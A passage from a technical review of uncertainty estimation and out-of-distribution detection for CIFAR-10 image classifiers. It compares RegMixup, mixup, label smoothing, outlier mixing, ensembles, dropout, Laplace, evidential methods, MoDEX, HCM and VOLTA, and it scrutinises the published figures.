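A more serious problem is that the CIFAR-100 figures are identical for the two networks. The WideResNet and the ResNet-50 both have an AUROC of 88.61% with ordinary training and 89.63% with RegMixup, while their SVHN and Tiny ImageNet figures all differ. Two exact matches between five-run averages are very unlikely, so someone probably copied a pair of numbers into the wrong place, and the paper doesn't show which network they belong to. The SVHN and Tiny ImageNet results are safer to cite. With the ResNet-50, RegMixup improved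 on ordinary training by 2.2 points on each.

The ResNet-50 comparison also included fewer methods. Pinto and colleagues report that they left out SNGP and AugMix because they could not get good results from either with that network. These were the closest rivals, so the "best single network" claim is weaker for ResNet-50.

The paper also states that RegMixup beats a five-network ensemble in most cases, which holds for accuracy but not for OOD detection with CIFAR-10 as the training set. RegMixup was more accurate in all eight comparisons on CIFAR-10 and its shifted versions, across the two networks. The ensemble was better at OOD detection in five of six comparisons, the exception being Tiny ImageNet with the WideResNet.

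Adding the ordinary loss on clean images to CutMix did not consistently improve its AUROC. With the WideResNet, AUROC fell from 92.3% to 89.5% on SVHN, rose from 88.7% to 89.2% on CIFAR-100 and did not change on Tiny ImageNet. If mixup's problem is the absence of clean images, the added loss should have helped CutMix too, so RegMixup's gain may have another cause. CutMix alone had a higher AUROC than RegMixup on Tiny ImageNet (91.7% against 90.2%), but its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 71.4%, well below that of ordinary training.

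### Whether the gain depends on the score

Pinto and colleagues did not use the same uncertainty score for every method. They tried several and kept the one that suited each method best, in order to make the baselines as strong as possible. For most methods they used the Dempster–Shafer score:

S = 10 / (10 + Σ exp(z_k))

The Dempster–Shafer score falls as the sum of exponentials rises, so it ranks images exactly as energy does. For mixup, the RegMixup paper used softmax entropy instead, because the Dempster–Shafer score made mixup's results worse. The large gap between mixup and RegMixup would therefore have been even larger with energy for both. If the paper chose which score to keep by its results on the OOD test sets, all the figures are slightly optimistic.

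They also fitted a Gaussian to the features of each class, much as DDU does. On CIFAR-10, this density score was competitive with the Dempster–Shafer score and sometimes slightly better. On CIFAR-100, it did very poorly, and the result depended on how they stabilised the matrix inversion. This is consistent with the problem of singular covariance matrices when each class has only 500 training images.

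Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without mixup and applied a range of existing detectors to OpenOOD's six OOD sets. The table shows AUROCs in percent, without and with mixup.

| Score | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Average of six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.0 → 83.9 | 88.8 → 83.8 | 88.1 → 84.4 |
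| Energy | 87.3 → 75.5 | 85.4 → 55.4 | 88.7 → 73.4 |
| ODIN | 85.5 → 66.3 | 82.4 → 39.1 | 87.3 → 66.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.9 → 85.6 | 94.3 → 96.4 | 89.6 → 91.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 88.3 → 89.7 | 93.5 → 96.0 | 91.1 → 92.8 |
| ViM | 84.2 → 82.0 | 90.1 → 92.6 | 88.4 → 88.7 |
| Ensemble | 89.2 → 90.0 | 90.5 → 92.3 | 90.2 → 91.2 |

(For nearest neighbours, the paper prints averages of 91.3% and 93.8%, but its six individual results average 91.1% and 92.8%.)

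Mixup hurt the scores that use only the outputs of a single network and helped those that measure distance in feature space. Energy lost 15.3 points on average, while MSP lost 3.6. ODIN's AUROC on SVHN fell below 50%, so it usually scored SVHN's house numbers as more in-distribution than CIFAR-10 photographs. Nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis improved on both sets shown here. ViM, which combines a distance with the energy, gained on SVHN and lost on CIFAR-100.

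This division has exceptions. The average AUROC of NCI, which also uses the features, fell from 90.5% to 82.0%. That of fDBD, which uses the distance to decision boundaries, fell from 76.3% to 20.5%. Changing the sign of the fDBD score would turn 20.5% into 79.5%, so mixup reversed the score's meaning rather than removing its information.

Choi and colleagues conclude that mixup does not generally improve existing detectors but particularly suits their own method, HCM. HCM splits the network's output into a length and a direction, and measures uncertainty by how far the direction vector's own length is from 1. Training on hard labels pushes each prediction towards one class, while mixed images provide examples between classes. In the appendix tables, mixup raised HCM's average AUROC from 85.0% to 90.3%, a gain of 5.3 points, although the accompanying text gives 6.4. Even with mixup, HCM remained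 slightly behind the nearest-neighbour detector on a network trained without mixup.

These results support the finding that mixup alone weakens output-based detection, but they don't test RegMixup. Choi and colleagues also describe blending up to 20 images in their own method, so their mixing may have been stronger than usual. Zhang and colleagues, however, count RegMixup among the data augmentations in OpenOOD v1.5 and find that these augmentations help OOD detection in both the standard and full-spectrum settings.

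Researchers who use RegMixup as a baseline on CIFAR-10 should report results for at least the MSP, energy and nearest-neighbour scores on the same trained networks. If RegMixup improves all three, the training has made OOD images easier to recognise. An improvement in only one might come from a change in the size of the logits.

### Label smoothing and the size of the logits

Label smoothing softens the labels without blending any images, which makes it useful for studying half of what mixup does. With a strength of ε, it replaces the hard label by

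y′_k = (1 − ε) y_k + ε/10

Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 gives a frog photograph a label of 91% frog and 1% for each of the other nine classes. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) studies how this affects a network's ability to reject its own errors.

They trained networks on ImageNet with different values of ε and ranked the predictions by MSP. Label smoothing could slightly improve accuracy over the whole test set, but it left more errors among the most confident predictions. When they allowed at most 1% of the accepted predictions to be wrong, every label-smoothed network had to reject nearly all images. Label smoothing also worsened the ranking for a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, without improving its accuracy.

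Adding about 51,000 sketches of the ImageNet classes to the test made the problem worse. When only the most confident 10% of predictions from a ResNet-50 were accepted, 6.4% of the accepted sketches were misclassified after ordinary training, 17.8% with ε = 0.1 and 27.4% with ε = 0.3. The sketches belong to known classes, so this tests errors under covariate shift, not OOD detection.

Xia and colleagues trace the effect to the gradient of the loss. Compared with the ordinary loss, label smoothing changes the gradient for the predicted class's logit by

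ε × (q − 1/K)

where K is the number of classes and q is the true probability of the predicted class. Take K = 10 and ε = 0.1. If the prediction is certainly right, q = 1 and the change is 0.09, which pushes the largest logit down. If it is certainly wrong, q = 0 and the change is −0.01, which pushes the logit slightly up. Training thus holds back the leading logit most where the network is correct, so correct predictions lose some of the confidence that should distinguish them from errors.

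The measurements agree with this account. Among predictions with the same top probability, the label-smoothed network had larger maximum logits on its errors than on its correct predictions, while the ordinary network showed little difference. Dividing the logits by their overall size at test time and using the largest normalised logit as the confidence recovered most of the lost ranking quality, but did little for networks trained with hard labels.

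A similar mechanism could explain why mixup hurts energy more than MSP, since energy depends directly on the size of the logits, but nobody has shown this for mixup. Xia and colleagues left mixup out of their experiments because it also changes the labels, and they mention only that other researchers have seen it harm the rejection of errors. RegMixup should suffer less, because half of its loss still uses hard labels. Its calibration temperature on CIFAR-10 was 1.12, which is above 1, as it is for an ordinary network.

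### Mixing in outliers

RegMixup's blends stand in for OOD images because it has no real ones. Mixture Outlier Exposure (MixOE) combines mixup with Outlier Exposure and blends a training image with a real outlier:

x̃ = λx_in + (1 − λ)x_out

ỹ = λy_in + (1 − λ)u

Here u gives each of the ten classes 10%. If λ = 0.6, a blend of a frog and an apple has a target of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 64% for "frog" and 4% for each other class. The loss has the same form as RegMixup's, with clean ID images in one part and blends in the other. It teaches the network to become gradually less confident as images become less like the training data, whereas Outlier Exposure adds only unblended outliers.

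Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, move the blending to the logits. Their Logit MixOE runs the frog and the apple through the network separately, averages the two logit vectors with weight λ, and applies the loss to the average. They also add a consistency term:

‖λz(x_in) + (1 − λ)z(x_out) − z(x̃)‖

This penalises the network when its logits for the blended image differ from the blend of its logits for the two original images. It is meant to prevent sudden jumps in the output between ID and OOD images.

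Shinohara and colleagues tested both methods on fine-grained photographs of birds, aircraft and butterflies, and held out some classes as OOD images. They took their training outliers from a large web collection after removing those three categories. The table shows their results in percent for birds with α = 1.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MixOE | 84.9 | 99.3 |
| MixOE with consistency term | 79.6 | 99.8 |
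| Logit MixOE | 82.8 | 97.6 |
| Logit MixOE with consistency term | 81.5 | 99.8 |

Blending the logits alone was worse than blending the images. On birds, the consistency term improved detection for both methods but lowered accuracy, by more than five points for MixOE. On aircraft, it improved both detection and accuracy. Most of the AUROCs are so close to 100% that the methods are hard to compare. The table also has no result for plain Outlier Exposure, so we can't tell from it how much the mixing contributes.

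None of these results are for CIFAR-10. To test MixOE there, one could use TIN-597 as the source of outliers and compare MixOE with Outlier Exposure on the same images. Comparing MixOE with RegMixup would instead show how much real outliers add to blends made from the training set alone.

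## Combining several predictions: ensembles, dropout and Laplace

RegMixup changes how a network is trained, but the trained network still makes only one prediction per image. A network trained from a different random start might make a different one. If five such networks label an image of a house number as frog, truck, frog, bird and ship, their disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer, even if each network is confident. Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace approximation all use this idea, but they differ in how they produce the extra predictions and how much computation they need.

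### Where the predictions come from

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) defines a deep ensemble as several networks with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training images. The ensemble's prediction is usually the average of its members' softmax outputs.

Some researchers average the logits instead, as in *Asymmetric Duos* (2025), and the result can differ. Suppose one member gives "frog" 99% and "truck" 1%, and another gives each 50%. Averaging the probabilities gives "frog" 74.5%, while averaging the logits gives it 91%, because the confident member has a much larger gap between its logits.

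Dropout sets a random subset of a network's features to zero at each training step and scales up the rest. It is normally off at test time, but Monte Carlo (MC) dropout keeps it on and runs the same image through the network many times, each time with a different random subset of the features.

Suppose dropout acts just before the final layer, removes each feature with probability 0.5 and doubles the rest. A frog logit of 6 that comes from a single feature becomes either 0 or 12. If it comes from 60 features that contribute 0.1 each, it stays close to 6, with a standard deviation of 0.8. This kind of dropout therefore changes a logit most when the logit relies on a few strong features, and relying on a few features isn't quite the same as having little training data.

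The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It places a Gaussian around the trained weights, wider in directions where the training loss rises more slowly. The experimenter draws sets of weights from this Gaussian and makes a prediction with each. A common version applies this only to the final layer. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, that layer has 5,120 weights, so their full covariance matrix would have about 26 million entries. A Kronecker-factored approximation (KFAC) replaces it with a 512 × 512 matrix and a 10 × 10 matrix, which have about 262,000 entries in all.

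| Method | Training | Storage | Work per test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | Five networks | Five networks | Five full passes |
| MC dropout, 20 samples | One network | One network | 20 full passes, or one pass and 20 final layers if dropout acts only before the final layer |
| Last-layer Laplace, 20 samples | One network, plus a pass through the training images | One network and two small matrices | One pass and 20 final layers |

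According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), ensembles need about as much compute for prediction as other approximate Bayesian methods, so their main disadvantage is the extra training and storage. Reporting a mean over three independent ensembles of five means training 15 networks. At Jordan's figure of about five minutes per ResNet-18 run, this takes about 75 minutes on CIFAR-10. *Asymmetric Duos* notes that the resources needed to train or deploy several large pretrained networks may be prohibitive.

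### Splitting the entropy

Once there are M predictions for an image, the entropy of their average splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = I + (1/M) Σ H(p⁽ᵐ⁾)

Here p⁽ᵐ⁾ is the m-th prediction and p̄ is the average of all M. The left side is the predictive entropy, a measure of total uncertainty. The last term, the average entropy of the separate predictions, estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The difference I is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of network. It measures how much the predictions disagree and estimates epistemic uncertainty. The split works only if p̄ is an average of probabilities. With averaged logits, the difference can be negative, as it is in the 99% and 50% example.

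The table shows three pairs of predictions for a choice between cat and dog, with entropies in nats.

| Two members' probabilities for "cat" | Average | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 80% and 20% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 100% and 0% | 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The averaged prediction is the same in every row, so it doesn't show whether the members' individual predictions were uncertain or contradicted each other. *JUCAL* (2026), a calibration method for ensembles, treats both as good reasons for uncertainty but calibrates the two kinds separately because they can lead to very different decisions.

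An ensemble's predictive entropy is the sum of its mutual information and its members' average entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues use this split to explain why entropy from a single network is unreliable. Suppose two images have the same predictive entropy, but the first has higher mutual information. Its average entropy must then be lower, so at least one member gives it a lower entropy than the second image. Someone using only that member would judge the first image less uncertain, even though its mutual information is higher.

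### Five networks compared with one

The DDU and RegMixup papers both tested five-member ensembles of WideResNet-28-10 networks. The table shows their AUROCs in percent, from 2021 and 2022.

| Paper and method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDU paper, single network, softmax entropy | 94.44 | 89.39 | 88.42 |
| DDU paper, ensemble, predictive entropy | 97.73 | 92.13 | 90.06 |
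| DDU paper, ensemble, mutual information | 97.18 | 91.33 | 90.90 |
| RegMixup paper, single network | 96.00 | 88.61 | 86.44 |
| RegMixup paper, ensemble | 97.53 | 91.25 | 89.52 |
| RegMixup paper, last-layer Laplace | 94.17 | 89.33 | 87.81 |

The ensembles scored 1.5 to 3.3 points higher than the single networks, although the CIFAR-100 figure for RegMixup's single network may be a copying error. The ensembles also raised accuracy by 0.6 points in both papers. DDU and RegMixup are attempts to get similar gains from one network.

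Last-layer Laplace did less well, beating the ordinary network by 0.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.4 on Tiny ImageNet but falling 1.8 points behind it on SVHN. With a ResNet-50, Pinto and colleagues found differences of less than a point on all three sets. One likely reason is that every sample of the final layer's weights is applied to the same feature vector, so sampling can't undo feature collapse. The members of an ensemble learn their features separately, so they are less likely to confuse the same images.

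*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, but adds that their advantage narrows when the individual members are properly calibrated. Ensembles don't always improve out-of-distribution detection. On ImageNet-O, a set of images from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Pinto and colleagues' ensemble had an AUROC of 53.3%, compared with 56.0% for a single network.

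### Why predictive entropy can beat mutual information

In the DDU paper, predictive entropy scored higher than mutual information by 0.6 points on SVHN and 0.8 on CIFAR-100, but lower by 0.8 on Tiny ImageNet. The first two results are surprising if OOD detection is a test of epistemic uncertainty, because mutual information should then be the better score.

Predictive entropy also includes the average entropy of the members, which helps if it is usually higher for OOD images, as it often is on CIFAR-10. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) report that the entropy of a single ResNet-18 averaged 0.07 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.48 on SVHN. Few CIFAR-10 photographs are ambiguous, so adding the average entropy raises the scores of SVHN images much more than those of ID images. Mukhoti and colleagues make the more general point that when one kind of uncertainty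 is known to be low, predictive entropy is a good measure of the other.

Mutual information can separate ID from OOD images better than predictive entropy when some ID images are ambiguous. Suppose all five members of an ensemble give a smudged ID image of an animal 50% cat and 50% dog. Its predictive entropy is 0.69 nats and its mutual information is 0. For an OOD image of a house number, four members are certain of "frog" and one is certain of "truck", so predictive entropy and mutual information are both 0.50 nats. Mutual information correctly ranks the house number as more likely to be OOD, while predictive entropy ranks the animal higher.

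Mukhoti and colleagues observed this effect in active learning with an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks. On ordinary handwritten digits, the ensemble reached 90% accuracy with 155 labels when images were selected by mutual information and with 185 when they were selected by predictive entropy. When most of the available digits were ambiguous, predictive entropy fell further behind DDU as the number of labels grew, while mutual information remained effective.

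It also beat predictive entropy on ImageNet-O, by four to six points for ensembles of three networks. Ambiguity may contribute here too, since many ImageNet photographs contain several objects. But no ensemble exceeded 58%, so neither measure worked well.

### One size does not fit all

The entropy split is one member of a larger family. In their 2025 paper on choosing uncertainty measures, subtitled *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Hofman and colleagues start from a loss function. Total uncertainty is the expected loss of the averaged prediction, assuming that the correct class follows one of the separate predictions, chosen at random. Aleatoric uncertainty is the loss that would remain if we knew which one. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference:

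log loss: I, the mutual information

Brier loss: average over m of Σ (p_k⁽ᵐ⁾ − p̄_k)²

zero-one loss: average over m of [max p_k⁽ᵐ⁾ − p_c⁽ᵐ⁾], where c is the class with the highest average probability

If one ensemble member gives "cat" 90% and another gives it 60%, and both give the rest to "dog", the epistemic uncertainty is 0.063 for log loss and 0.045 for Brier loss. For zero-one loss it is 0, because both members choose the same class.

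Hofman and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared the three measures using an ensemble of five networks, dropout before the final layer, and last-layer Laplace. They took 20 samples per image for dropout and Laplace. The table shows AUROCs in percent, averaged over three runs.

| OOD set | Method | Log | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Dropout | 82.9 | 82.2 | 70.2 |
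| CIFAR-100 | Ensemble | 86.0 | 85.2 | 76.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Laplace | 84.5 | 83.6 | 80.8 |
| Places365 | Dropout | 83.7 | 82.8 | 71.4 |
| Places365 | Ensemble | 85.6 | 84.6 | 75.8 |
| Places365 | Laplace | 86.3 | 85.0 | 82.5 |
| SVHN | Dropout | 83.5 | 83.0 | 70.1 |
| SVHN | Ensemble | 87.2 | 86.8 | 77.6 |
| SVHN | Laplace | 86.5 | 85.6 | 82.6 |

Mutual information was best in all nine rows, but its lead over the Brier measure was at most 1.3 points. The zero-one measure was 4 to 13 points worse. It gives a score of 0 to every image on which the predictions agree about the class, so it can't rank those images.

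This doesn't contradict the DDU results, because Hofman and colleagues compared only epistemic measures on this task and did not include predictive entropy. They also didn't include a single network, so we can't tell from their table how much sampling helped. Their ensemble's 87.2% on SVHN is about ten points below the WideResNet ensembles, and *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) reports only 84.8% for an ensemble of five. These differences between papers are larger than the differences between samplers.

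Hofman and colleagues also prove that a measure built from the evaluation loss works best for selective prediction. The images accepted first count at every acceptance level, so they should have the lowest expected loss, which total uncertainty estimates. If the goal is to avoid wrong labels, the right score is therefore one minus the highest averaged probability, which is MSP applied to the ensemble. In an experiment with decision trees on a dataset of forest types, this score gave an average error of 20.4% over all rejection levels, compared with 27.6% for mutual information.

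The zero-one epistemic measure was the worst of the three for OOD detection but the best for active learning, where using it took the fewest labels to reach a given accuracy on handwritten digits and several sets of medical images. Hofman and colleagues explain that a new label is most useful when the predictions disagree about the class. If every prediction is "cat" and only the confidence differs, learning that the image is a cat changes little.

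### Cheaper ensembles

BatchEnsemble tries to avoid the cost of separate networks by giving all members a shared weight matrix W in each layer. Member i multiplies the entry in row a and column b by r_a s_b, where r and s are short vectors that belong to that member:

W_i = W ∘ (r_i s_iᵀ)

A 512 × 512 layer has 262,144 weights. Four separate networks need over a million for that layer, while four BatchEnsemble members need 266,240.

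Zamyatin and colleagues compared it with the alternatives on ResNet-18 networks, averaging over five seeds. The last column shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the members' predictions, which equals the mutual information when all members have equal weight.

| Method | Accuracy, % | ECE, % | AUROC on SVHN, % | Disagreement on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1 | 3.4 | 89.3 | – |
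| MC dropout | 93.6 | 2.1 | 88.4 | 0.122 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2 | 0.7 | 92.4 | 0.277 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8 | 3.2 | 88.8 | 0.010 |

Dropout improved calibration but not detection. BatchEnsemble improved neither by much, and its members' predictions barely differed. In a smaller experiment on MNIST, the members' weights and predictions were almost identical.

Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small fraction of the weight combinations available to separate networks. Its members could still disagree despite this limit, so the measured disagreement is better evidence. BatchEnsemble's developers reported stronger results with larger networks and several times as many training epochs. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale but did not repeat the experiments with the original settings.

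Using a smaller ensemble also reduces computation. In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026), increasing one method's ensemble from five members to ten raised its AUROC by only 0.4 points on SVHN and 1.1 on CIFAR-100. That method represents uncertainty with a set of plausible probability vectors instead of one average, so ordinary ensembles may gain a different amount.

### Whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated

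The aleatoric and epistemic estimates from the entropy split may not measure different things. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) found that the two estimates were strongly correlated for ImageNet images and concluded that they hardly captured separate notions.

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object that correlation alone doesn't prove failure. If blurred images also tend to be unusual, two perfect estimates would rise together. They test the separation by changing one kind of uncertainty at a time. Training on between 1% and 100% of CIFAR-10 should change only the epistemic estimate, while giving a share of the training images random labels should change only the aleatoric one.

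With ensembles of ten networks, mutual information worked better as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty than average entropy did as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information fell as the training set grew, as it should, and adding wrong labels had little effect on it until nearly all the labels were random. But average entropy rose with more training data, although the images were no more ambiguous. It may have been too low for small training sets because networks trained on very few images memorised them and became overconfident.

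Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, identify a different problem, caused by the small number of members in an ensemble. Suppose four of five members are certain of "frog", and the fifth gives "frog" 99% and "truck" 1%. Only one member differs from the others, yet the average entropy (the aleatoric part) is 0.011 and the mutual information (the epistemic part) is 0.003. When all members are this confident, the aleatoric part must be larger, whatever the cause of the uncertainty.

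The constraint applies only where the average entropy is at most ln 2 / N for N members, which is 0.14 nats for an ensemble of five. Many CIFAR-10 images fall in this range. Christensen and colleagues prove the exact boundary only for two classes, but their results from simulations and trained networks agree with it for more than two.

They also trained networks on seven CIFAR-10 classes and used the other three as OOD images. The aleatoric estimate often detected these images better than the epistemic estimate did. As the networks grew from 4 to 41 million weights, detection improved, but mutual information fell to about 20% of predictive entropy. Adding ensemble members increased this percentage, partly because small ensembles underestimate mutual information. Raw mutual information values from an ensemble of five are therefore not comparable with those from 50 dropout passes.

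An experimenter who has each network's predictions can calculate AUROCs for predictive entropy, average entropy and mutual information with almost no extra computation. If average entropy does best, the ensemble may be a good detector, but its success is poor evidence that disagreement between the networks measures what they failed to learn.

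## Comparing a new uncertainty method with the baselines

A deep ensemble needs several networks because it measures uncertainty by the spread of their predictions. Many newer methods train one network to output that spread in a single pass. Their papers often report small gains over closely related methods, so readers need to check which older methods were included in the comparison and which network it was run on.

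### Evidential networks

An ordinary classifier outputs one list of class probabilities, while an evidential network outputs a Dirichlet distribution over all such lists. The distribution has one positive parameter α_k for each class k. The average probability of class k is α_k/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the parameters, and a larger α₀ concentrates the distribution more tightly around that average. Evidential deep learning (EDL), the original method, treats α₀ as the amount of evidence and K/α₀ as epistemic uncertainty, where K is the number of classes.

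Take a classifier with only three classes, cat, dog and frog:

| Parameters (cat, dog, frog) | Average probabilities | K/α₀ | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 | 0.167 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.10 | 0.022 |
| 28, 1, 1 | 93%, 3%, 3% | 0.10 | 0.004 |

The total variance is the sum of the variances of the three class probabilities. The first output would suit an image of a house number, and the second an ambiguous image that could show any of the three animals. Both outputs have a softmax entropy of 1.10 nats, so entropy can't be used to distinguish them, but α₀ can.

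It is hard to teach the network how large α₀ should be, because a training label gives only the class. If the loss depends only on the average probabilities, doubling every α_k leaves it unchanged, so the labels can't determine the right amount of evidence. Evidential methods therefore add other terms to the loss, and the resulting uncertainty depends partly on which terms are chosen. *Courtroom Analogy* acknowledges this limitation for single-pass methods in general, including its own. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, 2026) adds that EDL's uncertainty can even rise as the training set grows.

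Later evidential methods also use techniques from the distance methods. DAEDL fits Gaussians to the features after training, much as DDU does, and uses the feature density when computing the evidence. F-EDL replaces the Dirichlet with a more flexible distribution and applies spectral normalisation to the network. DDU is an obvious baseline for both, because without it we can't tell how much the Dirichlet, or its replacement in F-EDL, adds to the density or the spectral normalisation.

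### MoDEX: one expert per class

*Courtroom Analogy* compares classification to a trial in which one advocate argues for each class. Its method, MoDEX (Mixture of Dirichlet Experts), outputs three numbers per class: shared evidence α_k, a strength τ_k with which the advocate for class k pushes its own case, and a weight ω_k for that advocate. The opinion of advocate k is a Dirichlet distribution with τ_k added to the k-th parameter, and the final prediction is the weighted mixture of these opinions:

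Σ ω_k Dir(α + τ_k e_k)

Here e_k is 1 for class k and 0 elsewhere. If all the τ_k are equal, the mixture reduces to F-EDL. MoDEX measures epistemic uncertainty as the total variance, which splits into disagreement between the advocates and uncertainty within each opinion.

Suppose an image of a smudged animal gives shared evidence of 2, 2 and 1, and the cat and dog advocates each have strength 10 and half the weight. The cat advocate's average prediction is 80% cat, and the dog advocate's is 80% dog. Their disagreement contributes 0.222 to the variance and the uncertainty within their opinions contributes 0.021, for a total of 0.243. Suppose an image of a house number gives shared evidence of 1, 1 and 1, and every advocate has strength 1 and equal weight. The total variance is then 0.167, so ranking by total variance would make the ambiguous ID image seem more unfamiliar than the OOD one.

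A trained network may not produce such outputs. The paper's test on Dirty-MNIST, which includes ambiguous digits, is reassuring. On a version with very unequal class sizes, MoDEX and DDU distinguished the digits from clothing images about equally well, with AUPRs of 98.9% and 98.8%, a difference within the reported deviations. MoDEX was far more accurate at classifying the digits (69% against 54%).

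Two extra loss terms keep the weights and strengths from degenerating. Without these terms, the AUPR on SVHN fell from 91.6% to 79.5% and varied by 11 points between runs. The extra outputs add under 1% to the size of the CIFAR-10 network. Scoring a batch of 64 images took 14 milliseconds, compared with 35 milliseconds for an ensemble of five and 60 for dropout with ten samples.

### Possibilistic and credal predictors

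Probabilities must sum to one, so even complete ignorance has to look like some particular distribution. Possibility theory drops that rule. The most plausible option gets the value 1, the others get values between 0 and 1, and total ignorance gives every option a 1. Ni and colleagues use it to derive a new loss, which they call DAPPr:

1. Give every setting of the network's weights a plausibility, exp(−training loss), divided by the same quantity for the best setting.
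2. For a given image, give each prediction the plausibility of the best weights that would produce it.
3. Train a network whose Dirichlet-shaped output approximates this function in one pass.

Nobody can search every possible setting of the weights for step 2, so Ni and colleagues assume that a large network can change its prediction for one training image without fitting the others any worse. Under this assumption, the plausibility of a prediction for an image labelled "cat" equals the probability it gives to "cat".

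Suppose the network outputs parameters of 4, 2 and 2 for that image. The resulting function overstates plausibility most at the prediction 43% cat, 29% dog, 29% frog, where it gives 0.92 instead of 0.43. Training lowers the value at that point, and a second loss term penalises evidence for the wrong classes. At test time, DAPPr uses K/α₀ as the epistemic score, as EDL does, so the two methods differ mainly in their loss.

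The derivation gives the loss a clearer justification than EDL's loss has, but the simplifying assumption makes the target function the same for every training image labelled "cat", however many similar images the dataset contains. High uncertainty on an image of a house number therefore still has to come from the way the network generalises.

A credal predictor outputs a set of probability vectors. Löhr and colleagues build theirs, CreWare, from the training images near the test image in feature space. Each training image counts as evidence for its own class, with a weight between 0 and 1 that falls with distance. If e is the total weight and p̂ the weighted share of each class, the set contains every p with

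KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ ln(1/c) / e

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p is from p̂, and c is the lowest plausibility the user accepts. For example, with two classes, c = 0.5 and a local estimate of 90% cat, the set runs from 75% to 98% cat if the total weight is 10, and from 34% to almost 100% if the total weight is 1.

CreWare is thus related to nearest-neighbour methods and just as vulnerable to feature collapse, which would make its set of plausible probabilities too narrow for an image of a house number. Löhr and colleagues designed it for decisions that must avoid very large losses, where the range of plausible probabilities matters more than a ranking of images. Anyone using it as an OOD detector should compare it with a nearest-neighbour score on the same features.

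### Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping and VOLTA

HCM needs neither a distribution nor a set. Choi and colleagues train its length R and direction vector d so that their product matches the label, written as ten zeros and ones. The score is

S = R × | ‖d‖ − 1 |

If an image is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, the output that minimizes expected squared error is 0.5 for each of those two classes and 0 for the rest. That vector has length 0.71, so with R = 1 the score is 0.29. An even split over all ten classes has length 0.32 and a score of 0.68.

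Choi and colleagues prove that when R is nearly right, the prediction error can't be much smaller than S. A high score therefore guarantees a large error, but a low score doesn't guarantee a small one, because a network that confidently classifies a house number as a frog also outputs a vector of length 1.

In the paper's main comparison, HCM with mixed images had an average AUROC of 89.5% over OpenOOD's six sets, above MSP but below the ensemble and nearest neighbours. Its FPR95, where lower is better, was 42%, which was worse than MSP's 37% and nearest neighbours' roughly 31%.

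HCM's advantage is speed. It took 0.19 milliseconds per image, about as long as MSP, while the nearest-neighbour search took 0.51 to 0.66. That difference is small compared with the 1.6 to 1.8 milliseconds that dropout took with 50 samples. On CIFAR-10, few users would give up 1.5 points of AUROC to save a third of a millisecond, though the search takes longer on a larger training set.

Ray and Srivastava's VOLTA is even simpler. It scales the features to a fixed length, compares them with one learned prototype per class, trains with the ordinary cross-entropy loss and applies temperature scaling afterwards. Its ECE is 1.0%, compared with 4.4% to 10.2% for the baselines. The baselines include temperature scaling, which reached an ECE below 1% in Guo and colleagues' experiments. If the 4.4% to 10.2% range includes temperature scaling, that baseline was probably weak.

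### What the four comparisons include

The table lists the CIFAR-10 experiments for the four methods with published detection results.

| Method | Backbone | ID accuracy, % | OOD sets | Detection measure | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoDEX | VGG-16 | 92.5 | SVHN, CIFAR-100 | AUPR with ID positive, also AUROC | Several, with deviations |
| DAPPr | VGG-16 | 92.0 | SVHN, CIFAR-100 | AUPR with ID positive | 5 |
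| HCM with mixed images | ResNet-18 | – | OpenOOD's six | AUROC, FPR95 | 5 |
| VOLTA | Deep encoder with prototypes | up to 86.4 | CIFAR-100, SVHN, noise | AUROC, AUPR, FPR95 | 3 |

The next table shows which of four strong baselines appear in the main comparisons, and the margin over the best competing single network.

| Method | DDU | RegMixup | Nearest neighbours | Ensemble | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
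| MoDEX | Only on Dirty-MNIST | No | No | Yes | AUPR +0.38 on SVHN, +0.91 on CIFAR-100 |
| DAPPr | No | No | No | Yes | AUPR +0.52 on SVHN, +0.45 on CIFAR-100 |
| HCM with mixed images | No | No | Yes | Yes | AUROC about 1.5 below nearest neighbours |
| VOLTA | No | No | No | No | ECE 3.4 points lower |

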